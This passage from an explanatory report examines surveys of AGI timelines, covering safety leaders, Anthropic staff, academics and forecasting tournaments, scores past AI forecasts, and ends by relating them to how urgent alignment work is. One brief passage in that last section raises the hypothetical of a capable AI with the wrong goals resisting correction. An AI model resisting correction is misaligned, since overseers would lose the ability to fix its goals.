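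## Surveys of safety specialists, laboratory staff and other AI researchers

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel mixes experts from several fields. Other recent surveys have covered a single community, such as AI safety leaders or the staff of one AI company, and the choice of community can greatly affect the forecast. In February 2026, a group of AI safety leaders gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, while the panel's answers two months later imply a 50% chance by about 2057.

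### Safety leaders

The safety leaders answered the survey before attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on human extinction and similar risks. Fifty-nine of them agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

The survey defined AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counted if machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, even if no employer had adopted them.

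| | 25% year | 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2033 |
| Middle half of answers | 2028–2031 | 2031–2036 |
| Full range | 2026–2040 | 2027–2045 |
| People answering | 48 | 59 |

About 22% of the leaders gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and 73% did so for 2035. The middle half of their 50% years spans five years, compared with 40 in the Winter Intelligence poll of 2011. The leaders do agree more closely with one another, but much of this eightfold difference comes from their dates being closer. Five years is about 70% of the seven-year wait until 2033, while 40 years was about as long as the whole wait until 2050.

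The definition of an automatable role comes almost word for word from the conference surveys' question about full automation of labour. In 2023, answers to that question gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, 83 years later than the leaders' date. Differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the whole gap, because the leaders answered 28 months later and were asked about automating only 90% of roles. In Gruetzemacher's 2018 survey, raising the threshold from 90% of paid tasks to 99% added 25 years to the median.

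The leaders' forecasts are also hard to compare with those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's definition left out physical work, which should have made its dates earlier. One safety leader would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. But the panel's definition also required AI to outperform very good professionals in every office occupation, which could easily push the dates back further than leaving out physical work brings them forward.

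How the organisers chose attendees is a bigger problem for treating 2033 as an expert consensus. One critic objected that they had invited people partly for sharing particular ideas, then recommended memos by prominent members of the same circle before polling everyone. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for such views, but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos. The memos were about which risks deserve more money, so they probably affected the predicted dates less than the invitations did. People who expect AGI in 2100 have little reason to build careers on preventing AI catastrophes, so they would rarely be at the summit.

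### Researchers at frontier laboratories and universities

Many people who expect AGI soon think that AI will take over AI research and speed up its own development. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, which the study defines as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

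The groups interviewed differed over how clear the route to automated AI research looked. Most of the frontier-company researchers thought steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. Former company researchers had mixed views. The interviewers did not report AGI dates for each group.

One researcher at a frontier company thought the remaining progress was regular enough to forecast a date. By their estimate, the length of task AI agents can handle had to double perhaps five more times to reach 40 hours of human work. Assuming a doubling every four months, that would take 20 months, until about spring 2027. A PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field's direction, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance.

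A person's employer only roughly predicted their view, though. The same student expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two, and one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could keep improving themselves. The others mostly disagreed about when this would happen, how fast, and what might hinder it.

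The sample is too small and too selective to show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. They looked for people who disagreed with one another, which is useful for collecting arguments.

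They also used the AI model Claude to sort participants into categories such as "clear path" and "major obstacles". Their published example of a sorting prompt includes the participant's type of employer. If the other prompts did too, Claude could have chosen the stereotypical answer for each group when a transcript was ambiguous. Sorting the transcripts again with the employer hidden would be an easy way to check this.

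The interviews reveal more about the working cultures behind these views. Researchers at the companies said their leaders encouraged regular conversations about self-improving AI. One academic said that people who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. Some academics who expect rapid progress may therefore not say so, while some company researchers may hear about it so often that they stop questioning whether it will happen.

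A much larger group, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. The statement can't be read as a survey, because it describes what companies believe without giving a date, and employees who disagreed didn't sign.

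### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, put mostly the same questions to a frontier company's staff and to US adults. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the full study, reports that 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults took part in August 2026. The summary is also the source for the last row below.

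| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say AI cuts a work task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |

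The question about a Nobel-level discovery allows the fairest comparison, because everyone was forecasting the same thing. Answers to the questions about people's own jobs also depend on what those jobs are, so a nurse and a programmer could agree about AI in 2030 and still answer very differently.

None of these figures is a forecast of AGI. A specialised system could make a prize-winning discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run a company's payroll. The 91% is the share of employees who said they expected the discovery, not the probability that it will happen. Nearly all of them might have said they expected it even if each thought it only slightly more likely than not.

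According to the Korean summary, the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, even though their expectations for 2030 differed so much. They also had similar ideas about the job market. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues think the groups have had different experiences of AI rather than different theories of how it affects the economy.

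When they put each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% among the adults and 17.1% among the staff. Differing beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that gap.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working about six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new tools, so hiring more productive people can't fully explain the company's gains in output.

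That experience is evidence about AI, but it comes from a company that has reorganised its work around AI and can fix its own tools. An employee could reasonably expect rapid progress in software and still be a poor judge of how soon machines will be able to do a plumber's job.

### Broad surveys of researchers

Surveys of a wider range of researchers suggest more caution, although the best-known ones didn't ask for dates. In a 2025 study for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an international society of AI researchers, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) cites this result and adds that 77% of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

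The 76% does not show that most researchers think AGI is far off, although people often read it that way. A researcher can doubt that today's methods are enough and still expect the missing ideas within five years, especially with so many people looking for them. It is also possible to think that scaling will work but that the necessary power stations and chip factories will take until 2045 to build. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. If developers add a new kind of memory to a language model and it reaches AGI, respondents could disagree about whether they had been right.

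O'Donovan and colleagues ran a far larger survey from University College London in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 randomly selected authors of AI-related papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

The team deliberately avoided asking for predictions. They argue that surveys such as the 2023 conference survey treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion normal in science. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team say that researchers' views were valuable for showing how people close to the technology see its risks, not for predicting anything.

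This criticism applies better to how people quote forecasts than to the forecasts themselves. Respondents to the conference surveys can express uncertainty through probabilities, even if a journalist later quotes only the median year. But O'Donovan and colleagues are right that some doubts can't be expressed as a probability. A researcher who thinks AGI is a confused idea can't properly express that view by choosing a year, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents complained.

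Avoiding predictions also has a drawback, because researchers' expectations then have to be inferred from their other answers. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risks, compared with 11% for malicious use and 7% for the effect on jobs. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The question doesn't fully support that conclusion, because someone who expects AGI by 2035 might worry most about mass unemployment and so be among the other 97%.

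### Do people closer to the work know more?

The simplest explanation for the early dates is that people who work closest to frontier AI have better information. One former company researcher told Field and colleagues that insiders remember what AI could do two and four years earlier, and also remember the arguments for an imminent slowdown that turned out to be wrong. Insiders may also see systems months before anyone else.

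The opposite explanation is that people who already expect AGI soon choose to work on it or on making it safe. Some interviewees mentioned "deep believers" leaving universities for frontier companies. The same question arose about the early dates AGI researchers gave in the predictions collected by 2015.

Selection alone could produce a gap as large as the one between the safety leaders and the panel. Suppose there are fifty equally well-informed researchers, and each names a different 50% year from 2030 to 2079. If the ten with the earliest dates go into AI safety, their median will be 2034.5, and the median of the other forty will be 2059.5. A survey would then find a gap of 25 years between the two groups and close agreement among the safety researchers.

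Real selection is less strict, because people also go into safety work for other reasons. Among the summit's respondents, the correlation between a person's AGI date and their estimate of existential risk was -0.25, so people with earlier dates tended to be only slightly more worried. Suppose that correlation holds among the fifty researchers, and the ten most worried go into safety instead of the ten with the earliest dates. Their average date would then be roughly five years earlier than the whole group's, rather than twenty. The true link could be stronger, since few people with late dates were at the summit, and a narrow range of dates tends to weaken a correlation.

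In another survey, beliefs about timing seemed closely tied to people's choice of work. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts whether AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. On a five-point scale, average agreement was 1.86 among safety researchers and 3.18 and 2.93 in the two other groups. These results fit well with the idea that people who expect AGI sooner are more likely to choose safety work, but safety researchers could also have changed their minds after they started studying safety.

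People who work more closely with AI do not reliably predict earlier dates. In Walsh's 2017 survey, readers of a news site expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than AI researchers did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. They worked in national security rather than AI research, so experience of building AI can't be the main reason for their answers. Selection may have affected this survey too. According to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

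O'Donovan and colleagues cite research on other technologies suggesting that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step away. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team as saying that their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment" in AI. The Anthropic results seem to point the other way, since the staff expected far more from AI than the public did. But both claims can be true, because an engineer might give AGI an earlier middle date than a commentator does, with a much wider range around it. The London team didn't ask for ranges, so their survey can't test this.

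It also isn't obvious which experts are closest to the technology. A professor who studies why language models fail and an engineer who trains the largest ones both work closely with it, but they see different parts. Either could mistake the views their workplace encourages for evidence, since the engineer's company needs investors to believe in rapid progress and the professor's reviewers reward criticism.

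Selection probably explains much of the safety leaders' early date, because they were invited for their interest in the dangers of advanced AI. Knowledge is a more plausible explanation for company researchers' forecasts, since they can see unreleased systems, though many presumably joined because they expected those systems to become powerful. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has too few members from leading AI companies to reveal much about this group.

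### How to separate knowledge from selection

Researchers could learn the most by surveying the same people before and after they join a frontier company. Suppose that academics as a whole expect AGI in 2050, while those about to join a company expect it in 2038 and, after a year there, in 2035. Of the 15-year gap, 12 years would have existed before they joined and three would have appeared afterwards. Comparing them with similar academics who stayed in academia would show whether forecasts had also moved three years earlier outside the companies.

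A standing panel could collect these answers, but it would need many more members than the current one, because few people change jobs in a given year. Asking current staff what they used to believe would be quicker but less reliable, since people tend to remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were.

People who have left frontier companies offer another way to test whether company culture leads staff to give early dates. They keep what they learned, at least until it goes out of date, but no longer depend on the company for pay or for people to talk to. If they still give early dates, the culture is less likely to be the cause. The four former researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views about the path to automated AI research. This counts slightly against the idea that everyone who has worked inside a company becomes convinced, but the sample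 is very small, and doubters may be more likely to leave.

Anthropic could use the answers it already has to compare its staff's expectations for 2030 with those of US adults who do similar work and report similar time savings from AI. If the gap nearly disappeared, differences in experience would be a plausible explanation. If most of it remained, something else would have to explain it, such as what the staff know about unreleased models or what they believed before they joined.

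An experiment could measure the effect of inside information more directly. A company could ask a hundred academics when they expect AGI, then give a randomly chosen half of them a month with its best unreleased model and its recent research results. If that half's dates then moved several years earlier relative to the others', the inside information would have caused the change, because the groups were chosen at random. The company would have to let the academics choose their own tests, since a month of impressive demonstrations would mostly measure how persuasive the company is.

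## How expert forecasts compare with what happened

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050. But the same people, or similar people, have forecast nearer events, such as when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and some of those forecasts can now be scored. Since 2022, experts have mostly predicted that technical milestones would come later than they did. Predictions of AGI itself, and of AI's effects on particular jobs, have more often been too early.

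### How to score a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about seven in ten of the events they call 70% likely should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts.

The Brier score is the squared error of a probability, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose Ana gives an event a 10% chance and Ben gives it 1%. If it doesn't happen, Ana scores 0.1² = 0.01 and Ben scores 0.0001. If it does, Ana scores 0.81 and Ben scores 0.98. If the true chance is 10%, Ana's forecast is exactly right, but Ben will get the better score nine times out of ten. Ana does better only on average over many such events, scoring about 0.090 to Ben's 0.098.

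For the same reason, we learn little when an early date passes. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, and the conference researchers surveyed in 2016 gave their harder version a 10% chance by 2025. Neither arrived by its date, but if those probabilities were right, each had a 90% chance of not arriving by then.

Long-range forecasts are also hard to score fairly before their deadlines. If experts give an event a 60% chance by 2040, it can happen in 2026, but nobody can say that it failed to happen until the end of 2040. The first long-range forecasts we can score are therefore the ones where AI moved quickly, so a list of surprises compiled in 2026 will make experts look more pessimistic about AI progress than they were. Questions that close on a fixed date a year or two away don't have this bias, because once they close, everyone knows whether the event happened.

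### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which they made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Four of them were about AI's abilities. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

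| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematics olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Much the same advances in language models probably lay behind all four results. If the results had been independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000, so both groups would have done terribly. If instead an olympiad gold guaranteed the other three results, the chance of all four was the chance of the gold, which was about 1 in 12 for the experts and 1 in 43 for the superforecasters. The experts may therefore have made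 one moderately bad mistake about the speed of AI progress rather than four.

The experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median expert had expected 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. Both technologies need expensive new plants, whereas a company can improve an AI benchmark score by releasing a better model.

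Over all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, which supports combining forecasts. But individuals did worse than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Even the medians did not clearly beat the trend formula.

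### Forecasts for the year 2025

A group that was much more excited about AI forecast benchmark results more accurately. Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 replied. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. AI Digest analysed the forecasts with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and one other group.

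| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two. The FrontierMath result is less impressive because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% at about the time people were answering. Respondents who knew about it had to predict a rise of 17 points rather than 39.

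These forecasters did worse on events outside the benchmarks. Their median forecasts were a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

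Respondents also expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one would still have produced only $19.2 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the actual share was about 0.6%.

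### Tasks in the conference surveys

Researchers who publish at AI conferences have forecast dozens of specific tasks, with mixed results. In 2016, they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a good high school history essay by 2026, and language models could do it by 2023. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could by then.

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do each of several tasks by 2028 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). One was building a website that processes payments, from scratch and without help, which coding agents can now do easily. Another was producing a song that people can't tell from a new one by a popular musician. Whether AI has done that depends on how many listeners it has to fool and how carefully they listen.

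If forecasters are well calibrated, AI should complete half of all tasks before their 50% dates, so completing one task two years early doesn't necessarily show that the forecasters were wrong. A fair test would list every task in advance and count the early ones after all the dates had passed, but most of the dates forecast in 2023 are still ahead.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR estimates how an AI agent's success rate falls as software tasks get longer, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. A model with a three-hour horizon may take only a few minutes to finish a task that would take a skilled person three hours.

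In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had made more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

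METR found that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If the 80% horizon kept doubling at that pace, it would go from 3.1 hours in early May to about 6.7 by the end of December. Todd wrote in October that his forecast of six hours seemed on track. The panel's median will probably be much too low.

On a second question, the experts cautiously gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. An increase from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 is little more than one doubling in over three years, so the median expert was in effect predicting a sharp slowdown. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028.

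A longer horizon isn't a direct measure of progress towards AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that METR's tasks lack the messiness of real software work, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others, and may therefore overstate progress. An agent could handle an eight-hour programming exercise and still struggle with an ordinary working day in which a customer changes the specification and two colleagues disagree about what it means.

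### The Millennium Prize Problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to any of seven famous problems. In 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that the middle half of answers ranged from 30% to 81%.

The following year, in September 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved before.

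On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result the same day.

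Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had checked the proof, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis.

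The panel's Brier score was fairly good. A 60% forecast for something that happens scores 0.16, better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. But the question was only about 2040, so the score doesn't reflect how early the solution came. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year, and roughly a 7% chance of a solution by September 2026. Even for an expert who said 81%, the chance by that date would have been only about 12%.

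Conference authors were further off. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. AI did so less than two years after the survey. Todd himself had estimated a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

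FrontierMath scores rose much faster than forecast too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would answer 55% of the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Todd puts the best score in September 2026 at 94%.

Todd suggests that one reason for misses like these is that steady progress tends to multiply a low score rather than add to it. A forecaster who sees a model's score rise from 2% to 4% in six months and expects 6% next will soon be far behind, because continued doubling would give 8%, 16% and 32%. The doubling can't continue indefinitely, since no model can score above 100%. Todd also expected generating new ideas to be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers.

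### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

In October 2026, Todd compared how accurate several groups' AI forecasts had been over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were usually too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

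That rule is loose, since it allows an event to take up to three times as long as predicted. Nobody has shown that it holds over longer periods, but if it did, a company leader's prediction that AGI is two years away would be evidence that it is two to six years away. Company leaders also have an unusual advantage, because they can see unreleased models and decide what their staff will build next.

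The comparison between superforecasters and experts has better support. Superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to all four AI results in the 2022 tournament. They also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. The superforecasters may have learned from this. By the spring of 2026, their forecasts were two years earlier than the experts' for eight-hour tasks and three years earlier for AGI.

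Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge. Several of the comparisons also use benchmarks in mathematics and coding, where AI has improved fastest. In his favour, Todd also scores his own forecasts and finds most of the early ones too slow. He notes too that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

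### Predictions that came too early

Confident predictions about AI have often failed. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent public predictions, had settled five of its eleven by September 2026. It counted the olympiad gold medal as a hit and the other four as misses:

- AI would make radiologists obsolete, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expected by about 2021.
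- AI would write 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei of Anthropic).
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman of OpenAI).
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk).

The one-in-five success rate means little, because the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions and counts one that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei's prediction may have been only somewhat early. Hinton's was wrong even though AI became good at reading scans, because radiologists do much more than that and hospitals still employ them.

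Forecasts of AGI itself have a worse record than forecasts of benchmarks. In MIRI's list of 95 predictions, 15 gave dates that had passed by 2012 without human-level AI. The 1972 poll of computer scientists is the only survey in the 2015 collection whose median date has passed. About 59% of its respondents expected human-level machines within fifty years, but none existed by 2022.

The failed AGI dates and the recent underestimates involve different people and different kinds of question, so they don't cancel out. The failed dates also came disproportionately from optimists, because the date given by a sceptic who said 2150 in 1972 hasn't passed yet.

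### Whether to move AGI dates earlier

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) argues that people should change their views now. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, even sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. Aaronson is impatient with people who respond to each new achievement by choosing a harder one that would really convince them.

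Anyone who named that milestone in advance should take it seriously now. But how far they should move their AGI date depends on how much more likely the milestone was if AGI is near than if it is far away.

Suppose a panelist thinks AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, with a 65% chance of AGI by 2040, or a slow one, with a 15% chance. The overall chance is then 40%. If AI solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, the panelist would recalculate that chance.

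| Chance of the 2026 solution on the fast path | On the slow path | New chance of being on the fast path | New chance of AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 86% | 58% |
| 30% | 20% | 60% | 45% |

In the first row, the solution was six times more likely on the fast path, so the panelist becomes much more confident that AGI will arrive by 2040. In the second, AI was fairly likely to do well at mathematics on either path, so the forecast barely changes. The second row fits someone who thinks mathematics is a special case, because computers can check the answers, which lets developers train models on enormous numbers of problems. It is much harder to check whether a model has handled a lawsuit or a difficult employee well.

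Some evidence supports the more cautious view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says experts disagree about whether the gains in reasoning will extend beyond mathematics and programming. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect scores to rise quickly and still put AGI decades away. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation in the 2022 tournament between people's short-run accuracy and their views about existential risk.

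Whether AGI arrives early also depends on how it is defined. If AI has to match people at ten kinds of work, and it matches them at nine five years earlier than forecast but at the tenth on time, AGI arrives on time. If the tenth kind involves persuading a frightened patient to have an operation, solving the Riemann hypothesis is little evidence of when AI will be able to do it. This objection is weaker if AI that excels at mathematics and programming can speed up AI research, because that could help AI reach the tenth kind sooner too.

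Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. The conference authors who gave 2047 answered in October 2023, before any of the mathematics results. The panelists whose answers imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057 answered in spring 2026, when they already knew about the olympiad gold and the record of 2025. So only later events, such as the two Millennium solutions, are a reason to adjust the panelists' forecast.

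The underestimates probably justify moving median AGI forecasts somewhat earlier, particularly those made before 2025, but they don't justify subtracting the 28 years by which conference authors misjudged the Millennium problems. The case for earlier dates is strongest for definitions of AGI that cover mainly research and software, and weakest for those that require machines to do every job.

The 2022 tournament will provide one direct test, because its participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If Bostrom does, both groups will have made a serious mistake. If he doesn't, both will get excellent Brier scores (0.0001 for the superforecasters and 0.0081 for the experts), but we will have learned very little about which group's forecasts for 2050 to believe.

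## What survey forecasts imply for the urgency of alignment work

People who think alignment research is urgent often cite forecasts of AGI. Their argument also depends on the research taking years and being worth much more if researchers finish it before AGI arrives. If both are true, a substantial chance of early arrival is a reason to start now.

### How the argument works

Alignment research plausibly takes years because researchers have to develop methods, test them on several generations of AI systems and get companies to adopt them. AI may shorten this by doing some of the work. Forecasters have presumably allowed for AI speeding up the development of AGI, so a funder comparing their forecasts with the time alignment research needs should allow for AI speeding up that research too.

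The claim that alignment work must be finished before AGI arrives is more controversial. Its supporters fear that a very capable system with the wrong goals could resist correction, so they think the methods have to work by the time somebody builds one. People who expect developers to fix AI's faults as they appear, as they do with other software, think the deadline is less strict. Some of the research may also be impossible until advanced systems exist. If a programme that finished late would still be worth half as much as one that finished on time, rather than nothing, the case for hurrying is weaker.

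If alignment work must be finished before AGI arrives, the chance of early arrival matters more than the median date. Suppose two groups of experts both give AGI a 50% chance by 2050, but one gives it a 2% chance by 2039 and the other 25%. An alignment programme that ends in 2039 would have a 2% chance of finishing too late if the first group is right, and a 25% chance if the second is.

### What a date leaves out

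A funder can use surveys of AGI dates to estimate the chance that AGI arrives early, but needs other evidence to judge how hard alignment is, how long the work will take and how much harm to expect if nobody does it.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found some evidence that disagreements about timing and harm are separate in a pilot survey of eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters. The experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. When both groups imagined that AI was already outperforming human researchers on month-long projects, their medians were nearly the same, at 20.5% and 18%.

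The experts and superforecasters remained far apart on extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was over 18% for each of four such events, while the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. Imagining a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. With only 18 participants, this result is only suggestive, but it shows how two funders could agree about dates and still disagree about whether alignment research is worth funding.

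A forecast also doesn't settle what people should want. In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 675 of the conference authors said what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose a slower rate than today's, 38% a faster one and 27% no change. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast but make different choices because they weigh security against innovation differently.

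### A thirteen-year programme

Suppose a foundation runs an alignment programme from 2026 to 2039. We can use the surveys' published figures to estimate roughly how likely the milestone is to arrive before the programme ends, if we assume that each forecast probability rises in a straight line between those figures.

The 2023 forecast put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, an average rise of two percentage points a year. At that rate, the chance reaches 34% by 2039.

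The same survey's forecast for full automation of labour was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. If the probability rises steadily between those dates, it grows by about half a percentage point a year and reaches about 11% by 2039.

The 2026 panel's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100, multiplied by a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 if it does).

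If the foundation waits five years, the programme ends in 2044. The HLMI forecast rises another ten points, to 44%, and the full automation forecast reaches about 14%. The panel's conditional forecast rises from 25% in 2039 to 50% in 2050, so it is about 36% by 2044. Multiplying that by 0.8 gives 29%.

| Forecast | Chance of being late, starting in 2026 | Starting in 2031 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
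| HLMI (2023 survey) | 34% | 44% | 10 points |
| Full automation of labour (2023 survey) | 11% | 14% | 2.5 points |
| AGI (2026 panel) | 20% | 29% | 9 points |

The straight lines introduce little error here. Adamczewski also gives the years in which the two 2023 forecasts reach 20%. Adding those points changes the HLMI figures to 35% and 44%, and the full-automation figures to 11% and 15%.

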